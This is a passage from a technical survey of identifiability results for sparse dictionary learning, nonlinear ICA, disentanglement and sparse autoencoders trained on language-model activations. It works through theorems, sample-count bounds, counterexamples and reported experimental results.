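Their proof uses hyperplanes, each spanned by all the atoms but one. There are only n of these, compared with C(n, k) subspaces in the earlier proofs. A k-sparse sample has at least n − k zero coefficients, so it lies on at least n − k of the n hyperplanes. Any n − 1 of the samples on a true hyperplane are assumed to be linearly independent. If an alternative dictionary lacks that hyperplane, each of its own hyperplanes can contain at most n − 2 of those samples. It can therefore represent at most n(n − 2)/(n − k) of them with at most k atoms each.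 If it represents more than that, it must include the true hyperplane.

For 16 atoms and k = 8, the limit is 28, so 29 suitable samples on each hyperplane are enough. Each sample can count toward eight hyperplanes, so the whole set must contain at least 58 samples. The formula (k + 1)·C(n, k) gives 115,830 for the same problem. In general, the number of samples needed under the hyperplane condition grows like n³/(n − k)², which is proportional to n when k is a fixed fraction of n.

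The independence requirement makes the theorem unusable for very sparse codes. With k = 3, each hyperplane needs 18 samples, any 15 of which must be linearly independent. The 18 samples have at most 54 non-zero coefficients across 15 atoms, so some atom appears in at most three samples. The other samples, of which there are at least 15, use only the remaining 14 atoms. They therefore span at most 14 dimensions and cannot be independent.

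Cohen and Gillis also show that the arrangement of the samples matters as much as their number. In the earlier example of three atoms with two active at a time, if only directions are drawn, the atoms become the corners of a triangle and the samples become points on its sides. Nine points, three on each side, can also lie on the sides of a second triangle that crosses each side of the first at those three points. The same nine samples then have two different dictionaries. This example refutes a uniqueness theorem that Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki published in 2005. It does not contradict the result for random coefficients, since random points line up in this way with probability zero.

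Nine points do determine the triangle if four lie on one side, three on the second and two on the third. Any line other than the first side passes through at most one of its four points, so three such lines cannot cover them, and any solution must include the first side. The two remaining lines can cover the three points on the second side only if one of them is that side. The last two points then determine the third side.

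### What particular objectives recover

These theorems apply to exact or nearly exact fits with k-sparse codes. Training usually minimises an objective instead, and the dictionary that minimises it may not be the true one, even when the k-sparse fit is unique.

The strongest algorithmic guarantees are for complete dictionaries. Cohen and Gillis cite Spielman, Wang and Wright, among others, for an efficient algorithm that recovers the dictionary from roughly n log n random samples when k is at most of order √n. Ignoring constant factors, that means about 34,000 samples and k up to about 64 for 4,096 atoms in 4,096 dimensions. Complete dictionaries are easier because each coefficient is a linear function of the sample, so an algorithm can search for linear functions that are zero on most samples. The coefficients are no longer linear in the sample when there is superposition.

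Gribonval and Schnass studied the objective that minimises the sum of absolute coefficients while limiting the length of the atoms. Sun and Huang (2025) write in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* that this work and most of its successors prove only local identifiability, and only for complete dictionaries with low coherence. Local identifiability means that no small change to the true dictionary improves the objective. An algorithm that starts close enough can find the true dictionary, but a distant dictionary may give a better objective value. The advantage of these results is that they typically need only on the order of n log n samples, some of which can be dense outliers.

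In *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, Schnass extends the local approach to superposition. K-SVD is a widely used algorithm that seeks the smallest squared reconstruction error for a fixed k. Schnass asks when the true dictionary is a local minimum of that error. She assumes that the coefficients are random with a symmetric distribution and that the atoms form a tight frame, meaning they cover all directions evenly.

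Sun and Huang aim for a global result. They define a dictionary as identifiable under a criterion if every global minimiser matches it up to order and scale. Let zⱼ be the list of coefficients of atom j over all samples. Their criterion, which applies to exact reconstructions, is equivalent to minimising

½ log det(DDᵀ) + √d · √(Σⱼ‖zⱼ‖₁²).

The first term measures the volume of the dictionary and increases as the atoms get longer, so it keeps the coefficients from shrinking to zero without a fixed limit on atom length. For random sparse codes, Sun and Huang claim that a constant times (n²/d) log(n²/d) samples are enough. Ignoring the constant, this is about 218,000 samples for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions.

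However, their condition on the codes is much stricter than one would expect from this number. It concerns all weighted sums of the codes, with weights between −1 and 1, after each atom's coefficients are rescaled so that their absolute values sum to 1 over the samples. For an overcomplete dictionary, these sums must include, for each pair of atoms, a vector with entries 1 and 1 for those atoms and another with entries 1 and −1. An atom's entry can reach 1 only if every sample that uses the atom has a weight equal to the sign of its coefficient, and it can reach −1 only if those weights have the opposite signs. If two atoms are active in the same sample, the first vector requires their coefficients to have the same sign and the second requires opposite signs. The condition therefore fails whenever two atoms occur together, so the proof of the sample count can't be correct for codes with two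 or more active atoms.

A weaker condition may be enough, since the uniqueness proof appears to use only vectors that the true dictionary generates. Sun and Huang's experiment also worked outside the stated condition. Their algorithm recovered a dictionary of 20 random atoms in 10 dimensions from 200 samples, each with five active atoms, with a total squared error of about 10⁻⁸ over several runs. The formula (k + 1)·C(n, k) would require 93,024 samples. But minimising the criterion is NP-hard, and no known algorithm is certain to reach the global minimum.

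The results compare as follows. Except in the work of Garfinkle and Hillar, the number of atoms must be known.

| Result | Dictionary | Supports | Coefficients | Noise | Known size | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | Spark above 2k, for the alternative too | All | No accidental dependencies, for the alternative too | None | Yes | Dictionary and codes |
| Hillar and Sommer | Spark above 2k | All | Random, or a specially constructed list | None | Yes | Dictionary and codes |
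| Garfinkle and Hillar | Independent atoms within any two supports that occur | A few, if they single out each atom | Any k samples from a support independent | Bounded | Upper limit only | Some or all atoms; their codes if they satisfy the spark condition |
| Cohen and Gillis | Linearly independent atoms | Enough samples on every hyperplane | Any n − 1 chosen samples on a hyperplane independent | None | Yes | Dictionary and codes |
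| Spielman, Wang and Wright | Complete | Random, k up to order √n | Random | None | Yes | Dictionary and codes, with an efficient algorithm |
| Gribonval and Schnass | Complete, low coherence | Random | Random | Some outliers | Yes | Dictionary as a local minimum |
| Schnass | Tight frame, can be overcomplete | Random | Random, symmetric | None in the basic model | Yes | Dictionary as a local minimum |
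| Sun and Huang | Full rank, can be overcomplete | One active atom per sample, under the stated condition | Widely spread | None | Yes | Dictionary as the global minimum; codes if basis pursuit is exact |

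## Identifiability when the data are a nonlinear function of the factors

The uniqueness theorems for dictionaries assume that each sample is a weighted sum of atoms. Most raw data do not have this form. A photograph depends on the position, colour and lighting of its objects, but is not a weighted sum of these factors. A network's activations are also a nonlinear function of its input, so before anyone fits a dictionary to them, it is an open question whether they reflect the factors behind the data at all. Researchers have mostly studied this question as an extension of independent component analysis (ICA).

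### Linear mixing

ICA starts from the linear case x = Dz, where D is a square invertible matrix and the factors z are independent. Comon proved in 1994 that if at most one factor is Gaussian, any invertible linear map of x whose outputs are independent recovers the factors, up to order and scale. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) restates this result for concept directions in a trained network.

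The reason is a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Each output of the linear map is a weighted sum of the factors, so if the outputs are independent, a non-Gaussian factor can contribute to only one of them. If only one factor is Gaussian, it can't contribute to two outputs either, because it would be the only factor they share and would make them correlated. With two Gaussian factors, the correlations can cancel, as happens when a round cloud of Gaussian data is rotated.

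### Why independence is not enough

Linear ICA works because the learner may only use a linear map to undo the mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence no longer identifies the factors once the learner may use nonlinear functions. Their construction turns any two continuous variables x₁ and x₂ into independent ones. It replaces x₁ with its percentile y₁, the fraction of samples with a smaller value, and x₂ with its percentile y₂ among the samples that have the same x₁. y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every value of x₁, so it is independent of y₁. With more variables, the construction replaces each one with its percentile given all the previous ones.

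For example, let the true factors s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observed variables be x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁. As long as the sum is at most 1, the construction gives y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2 and y₂ = s₁/(s₁ + s₂). Raising s₁ from 0.2 to 0.3 while s₂ stays at 0.6 changes both outputs, from (0.32, 0.25) to about (0.41, 0.33). Processing x₂ before x₁ would return the true factors, but nothing in the data favors either order. Because the mixing is linear, linear ICA would have recovered s₁ and s₂, and the false solution arises only because the learner is allowed to use nonlinear functions.

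### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged but make every output depend on every factor.

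One such function converts each factor to a standard Gaussian, rotates the result by 45 degrees and converts it back. With uniform factors, it sends (0.84, 0.50) to (0.76, 0.76) and (0.98, 0.50) to (0.93, 0.93). A decoder that undoes this function and then applies the original decoder produces the same data from the entangled factors, so no method that uses only the data can tell the original factors from the entangled ones.

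The same problem arises when the factors are sparse. If their density has a sharp peak at zero, the entangled factors have the same density and are just as sparse. Sparsity can identify a dictionary because the decoder is linear, which rules out functions of this kind.

Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn an encoder and a decoder while keeping the distribution of the codes close to a simple one, usually independent Gaussians. They trained six VAE variants on seven image data sets, with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds each, more than 12,000 models in total. On average, the training objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with a good seed and a poor regularisation strength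 scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good regularisation strength.

This matters more because Locatello and colleagues found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and the other label-free measures they tried did not reliably predict disentanglement. They also chose hyperparameters using a labelled score, then compared a new run at those settings with a randomly selected model. The new run did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the data set and score stayed the same, but in only 59.3% when the data set changed and 54.9% when both changed.

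These experiments covered small image data sets and VAEs of the time. The theorem applies to arbitrary generative models, but real data may have additional structure that a method can use. After this study, many researchers turned to settings where theory shows that such structure, or some weak form of supervision, is enough to identify the factors.

### Auxiliary variables

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the learner also observes a variable u, such as a class label or the time of a measurement. The factors must be independent for each value of u, but their distributions change with u.

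Suppose two independent factors are Gaussian with mean zero. In a segment of the data where both have variance 1, they form a round cloud, and rotating it leaves the distribution unchanged. In another segment, where the first has variance 4, the cloud is an ellipse, and rotating it by 45 degrees makes the two coordinates correlated. The same decoder has to work for both segments, so this rotation is ruled out.

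The proof for nonlinear decoders uses a subtraction. The density of x contains an unknown term that describes how the decoder stretches space, but this term is the same for every u. Without noise, it cancels when one compares a segment u with a reference segment u₀:

log p(x|u) − log p(x|u₀) = ½ Σᵢ zᵢ² (1/σᵢ²(u₀) − 1/σᵢ²(u)) + constant.

The left-hand side depends only on the distribution of the data, so it is the same for any two models that fit perfectly. With enough different segments, these equations imply that each squared factor in one model is a linear combination of the squared factors in the other, plus a constant.

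Each combination can have only one term. The points where z̃₁ = 0 must form a curve, because the two sets of factors determine each other continuously. If z̃₁² were equal to z₁² + z₂², z̃₁ would be zero only at the single point where z₁ and z₂ are both zero. A combination with a negative coefficient would be negative somewhere, and a square cannot be. Similar arguments rule out a constant term. So z̃₁ is a multiple of either z₁ or z₂, and the model recovers the factors up to order and scale.

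The general theorem covers other families of distributions, usually with recovery up to an elementwise nonlinear change. It needs nk + 1 values of u, where n is the number of factors and k here is the number of statistics that describe each factor's distribution. The changes between these values must also be linearly independent. For example, two factors with changing variances need three segments. Variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) would work, but (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) would not, because the cloud stays round in every segment. Gaussian factors whose means change while their variances stay fixed are another exception, because an orthogonal ambiguity remains.

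In a synthetic test with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, Khemakhem and colleagues obtained an average correlation above 0.95 between the recovered and true factors, while three types of VAE that were not given the segment failed. The theorem is hard to apply to language models because it requires at least as many observed variables as factors, which excludes superposition. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew an extension to discrete data, such as text, after finding an error in its proof.

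### Change over time and sparse mechanisms

Time can serve as the auxiliary variable without labelling. Hyvärinen and Morioka cut a time series into segments and trained a classifier to tell which segment each sample came from. In theory, a perfect classifier must learn how each factor's distribution changes. But Khemakhem and colleagues built a data set in which one variable was enough to identify the segment, and the classifier became highly accurate without separating the factors. Pairs of inputs that differ in only a few factors can also serve as extra information, an idea related to training SAEs on activation differences.

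Joshi and colleagues list mechanism sparsity as another source of strong guarantees. Lachapelle and colleagues developed this approach in 2022 for factors that change over time, assuming that each factor depends directly on only a few earlier factors or actions. Suppose a robot has two joints, each moved by its own motor. If the features are the two joint angles, each motor changes one feature, so there are two links between motors and features. If the features are mixtures of the angles, each motor changes both features, so there are four links. Penalising the number of links therefore favours the joint angles. If each motor moved both joints, the penalty would not favour them.

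### Trained predictors agree up to a linear map

A similar subtraction shows how much two language models with the same predictions must have in common. Let f(x) be the activation in the last hidden layer after the text x, and let g(y) be the vector that the model stores for the token y. The probability of y as the next token is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σᵥ exp(f(x)·g(v)).

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compare two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), that assign the same probabilities. The denominator cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens a and b, so

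f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).

If activations have d dimensions, the differences for d such pairs of tokens form the columns of the matrices L and L′, and Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x) for a matrix A that is the same for every text. The diversity condition requires that there be pairs that make both matrices invertible. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions, so meeting the condition requires at least 769 tokens with suitable vectors, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000.

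Roeder and colleagues tested the result in several settings. In a small classification problem that met all the assumptions, two networks with different random initializations converged to the same representation, up to a linear map and some estimation noise. On CIFAR-10 images, the representations learned in different runs were more linearly similar with more data and larger networks.

They also compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. Across models, the last hidden layers were much more strongly related by linear maps than three earlier layers were. This fits the theory, but the theorem does not strictly apply because the four models have different widths and do not make identical predictions. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer, whereas researchers often train SAEs on earlier ones.

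Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, remove the requirement of equal widths and the diversity condition. They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when suitable projections of their activations and token vectors are related by matched linear maps. The projections keep only what affects the predictions. For example, suppose the activations have three dimensions but all differences between token vectors lie in the horizontal plane. The vertical coordinate then has no effect on the probabilities, so another model with the same predictions could store any nonlinear function of the text there. An SAE trained on the whole activation could use atoms to represent this coordinate even though nothing about it is identifiable.

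Within the part of the representation that affects predictions, some properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, suppose a linear probe on the activation for a text can predict how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" were added. Under the conditions of Marconato and colleagues, a linear probe can do the same in every equivalent model. They note that real models may not make identical predictions, since a model of limited width may be unable to represent the distribution of text exactly. The formula also gives every sequence a positive probability, although some sequences never occur. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) investigates such properties empirically, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) examines whether next-token prediction is enough to learn concepts that people can interpret.

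### From a linear map to a basis

Linear identifiability does not determine which directions in the activation space are the concepts, because A can be any invertible matrix. Learning a sparse dictionary in a second step could identify them.

Suppose the first model's activations are exactly f(x) = Dz(x), where every code z(x) is k-sparse. The second model's activations are then ADz(x), so the dictionary AD fits them with the same codes. Because A is invertible, it does not change which sets of atoms are linearly dependent, so AD has the same spark as D. If the spark is above 2k and the texts supply enough samples for every support, Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to both models. Any dictionary of the right size that fits the second model exactly with k-sparse codes must then have the atoms of AD, up to order and scale. The features of the two models therefore match one to one, even if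 A is unknown.

For this argument to hold, the models must make identical predictions and satisfy the diversity condition, and the activations must come from the last hidden layer. The number of atoms must also be known, and the dictionary learner must find an exact fit. Even then, the argument shows only that both models have the same codes. Those codes are the factors that generated the text only if the activations are a linear function of those factors.

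The stability guarantees do not carry over in the same way, because A can change the angles between atoms. If two atoms are perpendicular and A stretches the direction halfway between them by a factor of ten, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.98. Noise that was harmless in the first model could make the two features hard to tell apart in the second. The stretching also makes a reconstruction error in that direction count 100 times as much in the SAE's objective. Two SAEs of limited size may therefore learn different features from models whose exact sparse codes are identical.

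### Sparse task predictors

Sparsity can also come from the tasks a representation is used for. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) consider many prediction tasks that share a representation, each using only a few of its features. Without a limit on the number of features, a linear predictor does equally well on the true factors and on any invertible linear mixture of them, so accuracy cannot be used to identify the right basis. With a limit, the true factors can have an advantage, because a task that depends on one factor may need several features of a mixture.

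Their theorem has the same two steps. First, if the inputs and the tasks vary enough and the distribution of labels determines the predictor's output, the representation is unique up to a linear map. Second, requiring each predictor to use no more features than the true one fixes the basis up to order and scale if two more conditions hold. The weights of tasks that use the same features must not concentrate on a smaller subspace. For every feature, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the others.

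This problem is equivalent to dictionary learning with tasks, rather than inputs, as the samples. Each feature is an atom, and each task's weights are a sparse code. Without noise, a task's labels across all inputs are a weighted sum of the features' values across those inputs. The condition on which features the tasks use means that for any two features, some task uses the first without the second. This is equivalent to Garfinkle and Hillar's requirement that the supports containing an atom have only that atom in common. Unlike the theorems that assume independent factors, the theorem for this problem allows the factors to be correlated.

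The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and an exact limit on the number of features. In practice, Lachapelle and colleagues replace that limit with a penalty on the size of the weights. On images of simple 3D shapes, their method recovered the factors well at some penalty strengths even when the factors were strongly correlated, whereas ICA applied to a learned representation became much less accurate. They did not find a way to choose the penalty strength without knowing the factors, since a good fit on new data does not show that the basis is right.

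### Concepts found after training

Leemann and colleagues start from a trained image encoder whose activations are a linear function of the factors, e = Dz, which is what linear identifiability guarantees. They ask when a method applied after training can recover z up to order and scale, and they prove identifiability for four methods. Two of these use the encoder's gradients instead of the distribution of the factors.

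| Method | Condition on the factors | Condition on the encoder | What the method looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Factors lie along perpendicular directions | Perpendicular directions with uncorrelated values |
| ICA | Independent, at most one Gaussian | D invertible | Directions with independent values |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None on their distribution | D invertible, and the encoder ignores changes that no factor can cause | Directions whose gradients involve separate pixels |
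| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None on their distribution | The same as for DMA | Directions whose gradients are perpendicular |

DMA assumes that each factor affects its own set of pixels in each image. If one factor controls a bird's wing and another its beak, two different mixtures of them would both respond to pixels in both regions, so the method can reject these mixtures. IMA allows the regions to overlap as long as the factors' effects on the image are perpendicular. Some mixtures can also have perpendicular gradients, so the theorem also requires that the sizes of the factors' gradients change by different ratios between some pair of images.

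Leemann and colleagues first checked these conditions on two synthetic data sets. In images of four bars, where the factors affected separate pixels but all gradients had the same size, only DMA recovered the factors perfectly. In images of a single bar that changed in colour, width and position, the factors' effects overlapped, and only IMA recovered them perfectly.

The next experiment used four types of VAE, trained on images of 3D shapes in which two factors were correlated. Each type was tested with three pairs of factors, giving 12 cases. On DCI, a disentanglement score between 0 and 1, DMA or IMA did better than the VAE's own features, PCA and ICA in 11 of the 12. The largest improvement over the VAE was from 0.497 to 0.641. In some cases the difference was well within the margin of error, for example 0.510 against 0.502 with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.08. In the remaining case,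 DMA reduced the score from 0.712 to 0.556.

For a classifier, the best method depended on how correlated the factors were. When they were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.652 and DMA only 0.369. At the strongest correlation tested, DMA was slightly ahead, with 0.435 against 0.409. Leemann and colleagues also applied DMA to a classifier of bird photographs with a 512-dimensional representation and searched for 30 concepts. One concept ordered the birds from black to white. They had no known factors to compare with, so they could only measure how well the concepts matched human annotations.

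In all four theorems, D is square, so there are exactly as many concepts as dimensions. None of them covers an overcomplete dictionary.

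## Uniqueness guarantees for sparse autoencoders

The uniqueness theorems for dictionaries apply to any method that reproduces the samples exactly, or almost exactly, with k-sparse codes. Whether they apply to an SAE therefore depends on whether it learns to do this. Song and colleagues argue that training pushes a TopK SAE towards the conditions for exact uniqueness. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate uniqueness result that allows for imperfect reconstruction.

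### The round-trip argument

Song and colleagues place three conditions on a TopK SAE. Every code has at most k non-zero coefficients, the SAE reconstructs every training activation exactly, and decoding any k-sparse code and then encoding the result returns the same code. The last condition, which they call the round-trip property, means that E(Dz) = z for every k-sparse z, where E is the encoder and D is the decoder.

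The round-trip property implies the spark condition. If two k-sparse codes z and z′ produced the same activation, the encoder would have to return both for a single input, which is possible only if z = z′. Each activation therefore has at most one k-sparse code, so the spark of D exceeds 2k. Hillar and Sommer's theorem then applies, with one SAE's dictionary treated as the true one and another's as the alternative. Given enough suitable data, the two dictionaries must match up to order and scale. This result concerns only whether different runs agree, because the argument does not involve true concepts.

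The SAE's training objective has no term that requires decoding a k-sparse code z and then encoding the result to return z. Song and colleagues derive this property from exact reconstruction and reachability, which requires every k-sparse code to be the encoder's output for some training activation. If z is the encoder's output for the activation x, exact reconstruction means that Dz = x, so encoding Dz gives z again.

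No finite data set satisfies reachability, because even a single support has infinitely many codes. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest diverse training data as an approximation. But if only some codes occur, the derivation proves the round trip only for those codes, which does not constrain the spark. For example, with k = 2 and the three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, an encoder that always uses the first two atoms reconstructs every point of the plane exactly and passes the round-trip test on every code it produces. But the spark is 3, so 2-sparse codes are not unique.

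### The amortisation gap

In superposition, a standard SAE encoder cannot have the round-trip property once two or more atoms may be active. Such an encoder either keeps each entry of Wx + b or sets it to zero, where each row of W holds the weights for one feature. Suppose atoms 1 and 2 are active with coefficients s and t. To return s for feature 1 whatever the value of t, the weights for feature 1 must have inner product 1 with atom 1 and 0 with atom 2. The same argument applies to every pair of atoms, so WD must be the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. But WD has rank at most d, the number of dimensions, so this is impossible when n is greater than d.

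Song and colleagues use an encoder of this type in their proof, with the atoms themselves as weights. They correctly derive the spark condition from the round trip, but no overcomplete SAE of this type with k ≥ 2 satisfies the round-trip assumption.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a similar limit. Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, whereas an SAE trains one fast function to encode all activations. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best codes this function can produce and the optimal sparse codes. They show that an encoder with one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity has a non-zero gap if the data include all codes with up to k ≥ 2 active atoms, even when the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property.

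An encoder with one linear layer followed by a threshold can't always compute the correct code, even when that code is unique and easy to find by geometry. Three atoms in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, are an example. If coefficients cannot be negative and at most two atoms are active, every point has exactly one code, because it lies between two neighbouring atoms. The encoder should return 1 for the first feature when the activation is the first atom alone, and also when the second or third atom is added to it. The second and third atoms must therefore each add zero to that feature's weighted sum. But the three atoms sum to zero, so the first atom is minus the sum of the other two and must also add zero. The encoder would then give the same output for the first feature at every point.

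The theorem does not quantify the gap. As a rough estimate, in 768 dimensions with random atoms, 40 active coefficients of equal size, and the atoms as encoder weights, each active feature receives interference from the 39 others that typically totals √(39/768), or about 23% of its correct value. Codes with only one active atom have no such interference. Guarantees also remain possible for particular distributions of codes, and O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier recovery results for ReLU autoencoders are of this kind. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

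O'Neill and colleagues report that more expressive encoders recovered synthetic codes much better for little extra computation, and that encoders with several layers gave more interpretable features on GPT-2. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares SAEs with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that computes each code separately. As the number of dimensions grew relative to the number of factors, FISTA's codes became almost perfect, while the SAEs' correlation with the true codes stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. The paper attributes this to the encoder. In another of its experiments, however, replacing only the SAE's encoder with FISTA still did worse than a method that used FISTA while learning its own dictionary, which suggests that the SAE's dictionary is the problem.

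The two explanations are compatible. Better codes help only if the dictionary is already good, as it was when Choi and colleagues improved an SAE's codes by optimising them afterwards. But a poor encoder can also cause a poor dictionary, because training fits the atoms to the codes the encoder returns.

### A stable dictionary is not enough

The definition of near-identifiability by Nelson and colleagues requires two runs to agree in both their dictionaries and their codes. If E and D are the encoder and dictionary from one run, and E′ and D′ those from another, there must be a matrix Π that reorders features and changes their signs such that, for almost every activation x,

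‖E(x) − ΠE′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D.

The definition sets no upper limit on the two errors, so a guarantee is informative only if it makes them small.

The codes need a separate condition because they can differ between runs even if the dictionary is the same. Nelson and colleagues prove that there is a dictionary for which any continuous k-sparse encoder can be replaced by another with the same reconstruction accuracy but different supports. For k = 2, such a dictionary could contain the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, and also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. Every other point in the plane can also be written using either pair, so one encoder can always use the first pair and another the second.

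This theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, not that trained SAEs have them. The dictionary in the proof would also be useless for a language model, because at k = 40 all of its atoms would lie in one 40-dimensional subspace and could not represent activations that vary in 768 dimensions.

### Near-uniqueness from conditions on observed codes

Nelson and colleagues rule out unstable codes with a relaxed form of the restricted isometry property (RIP). Checking the RIP inequality for every group of atoms is infeasible, so approximate RIP requires it, with constant δ, only for groups formed by combining the supports of two observed codes.

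The other conditions concern how the codes vary:

- For every atom, some two observed supports must have only that atom in common. This is a stricter version of Garfinkle and Hillar's requirement that the supports single out each atom. A concept that never appears without a broader one, such as Wimbledon without tennis, violates it.
- Within each observed support, the coefficients must vary in all k directions, with a positive probability density over some region.
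- Both SAEs must reconstruct almost every activation to within ε, and ε must be small.

Nelson and colleagues originally used a weaker form of the second condition. After the paper was accepted, they began to formalise the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and found a gap. The proof needs k sufficiently different codes that share a support in the first SAE and also share one in the second, but the original condition guaranteed only a shared support in the first. The new condition repairs the proof, although the Lean formalisation does not include the step that derives the required codes from it.

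Like Hillar and Sommer's proof, this one matches subspaces and then intersects them to match single atoms. Since reconstruction is imperfect, matched subspaces agree only up to a small angle, and approximate RIP keeps different subspaces far enough apart to avoid confusion. After reordering and sign changes, the distance between two matched atoms is at most

4√k (1 + 2/α) ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)).

Here α depends only on δ and falls from 1 to 0 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The number ζ measures how far the k different codes are from being linearly dependent. The bound on the codes is also roughly proportional to ε, so both differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero with everything else fixed.

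The theorem applies only if ε is at most ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(2 + α)). For activations of length one and k = 40, this limit is only about 0.007 even with the best possible values of δ and ζ. The lowest mean squared error that Nelson and colleagues obtained on a language model was 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.38, more than 50 times the limit.

The ζ that the proof guarantees is far smaller than the best case, because the proof divides the possible codes among all the supports that the second SAE could use, much as Hillar and Sommer divide samples among supports. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, this makes ζ less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. The theorem therefore identifies which properties help make an SAE stable, but it cannot certify any existing SAE.

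Approximate RIP is at least partly measurable. For a group of atoms S, let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products. Nelson and colleagues compute the average of (λᵢ − 1)², which is zero if the atoms are perpendicular. Comparing all pairs of codes would take too much computation, so for each activation they use the 2k features with the largest values before sparsification, reasoning that these atoms are the most likely to interfere.

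For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, this score is about 79/768, or 0.103. TopK SAEs scored 0.183 on the language model Pythia-160M, so their competing atoms overlapped more than random ones. However, the theorem depends on the worst eigenvalue, while the score averages over all of them. A single zero eigenvalue among the 80 would make the atoms linearly dependent but add only 0.0125 to the score.

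### Three changes to the TopK SAE

Nelson and colleagues identify three obstacles to identifiability in the standard TopK SAE and change one part of the model for each.

The standard encoder allows only positive coefficients, so an SAE that needs both directions along a line has to learn two opposite atoms. Two such atoms are linearly dependent, which reduces the spark to 2. Their first change keeps the k coefficients that are largest in absolute value, along with their signs. The second adds the approximate-RIP score to the training objective as a penalty. The third replaces the single pass through the encoder with five steps of the form

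z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b)),

where AbsTopK is the signed selection rule, b is a bias and S is a learned matrix. Starting from zero, each step can use the previous code to correct for interference between active atoms. Gregor and LeCun introduced encoders of this type in 2010.

They tested the changes cumulatively on synthetic data and on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Both tests used 768 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and k = 40. For each model, they trained SAEs with different seeds and matched their atoms. The table gives the average absolute cosine similarity of matched atoms (the dictionary MCC) and the code overlap, which is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in either. The synthetic results are for independent random atoms.

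| Model | Synthetic: squared error | Synthetic: dictionary MCC | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: dictionary MCC | Pythia: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed codes | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Signed codes, penalty and multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

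On synthetic data, the full model is almost perfectly stable even though its typical error, about 0.03, is several times larger than the theorem's limit. The theorem's conditions are therefore far from necessary.

Most of the improvement in the dictionary came from signed codes, which is unsurprising because the synthetic coefficients could be negative. A TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent 4,096 concepts in both directions. The penalty made no difference because random atoms already overlap very little. The multistep encoder raised the code overlap from 0.487 to 0.997.

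A further test shows that the simple encoder was the bottleneck at that stage. Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries learned with signed codes but computed new codes by orthogonal matching pursuit, which raised the overlap between runs from 0.487 to 0.914. The same change raised the TopK SAE's overlap only from 0.113 to 0.172, because its dictionaries differed too much between runs.

The synthetic codes were also easy to detect. Nelson and colleagues drew 4,096 Gaussian coefficients for each sample and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, so nearly all active coefficients were between about 2.6 and 4 in magnitude. Some concepts in a language model may be only weakly active, and interference can hide them. The full model was less accurate when atoms were drawn from clusters, so that some were similar to each other, with a squared error of 0.040, a dictionary MCC of 0.932 and a code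 overlap of 0.873.

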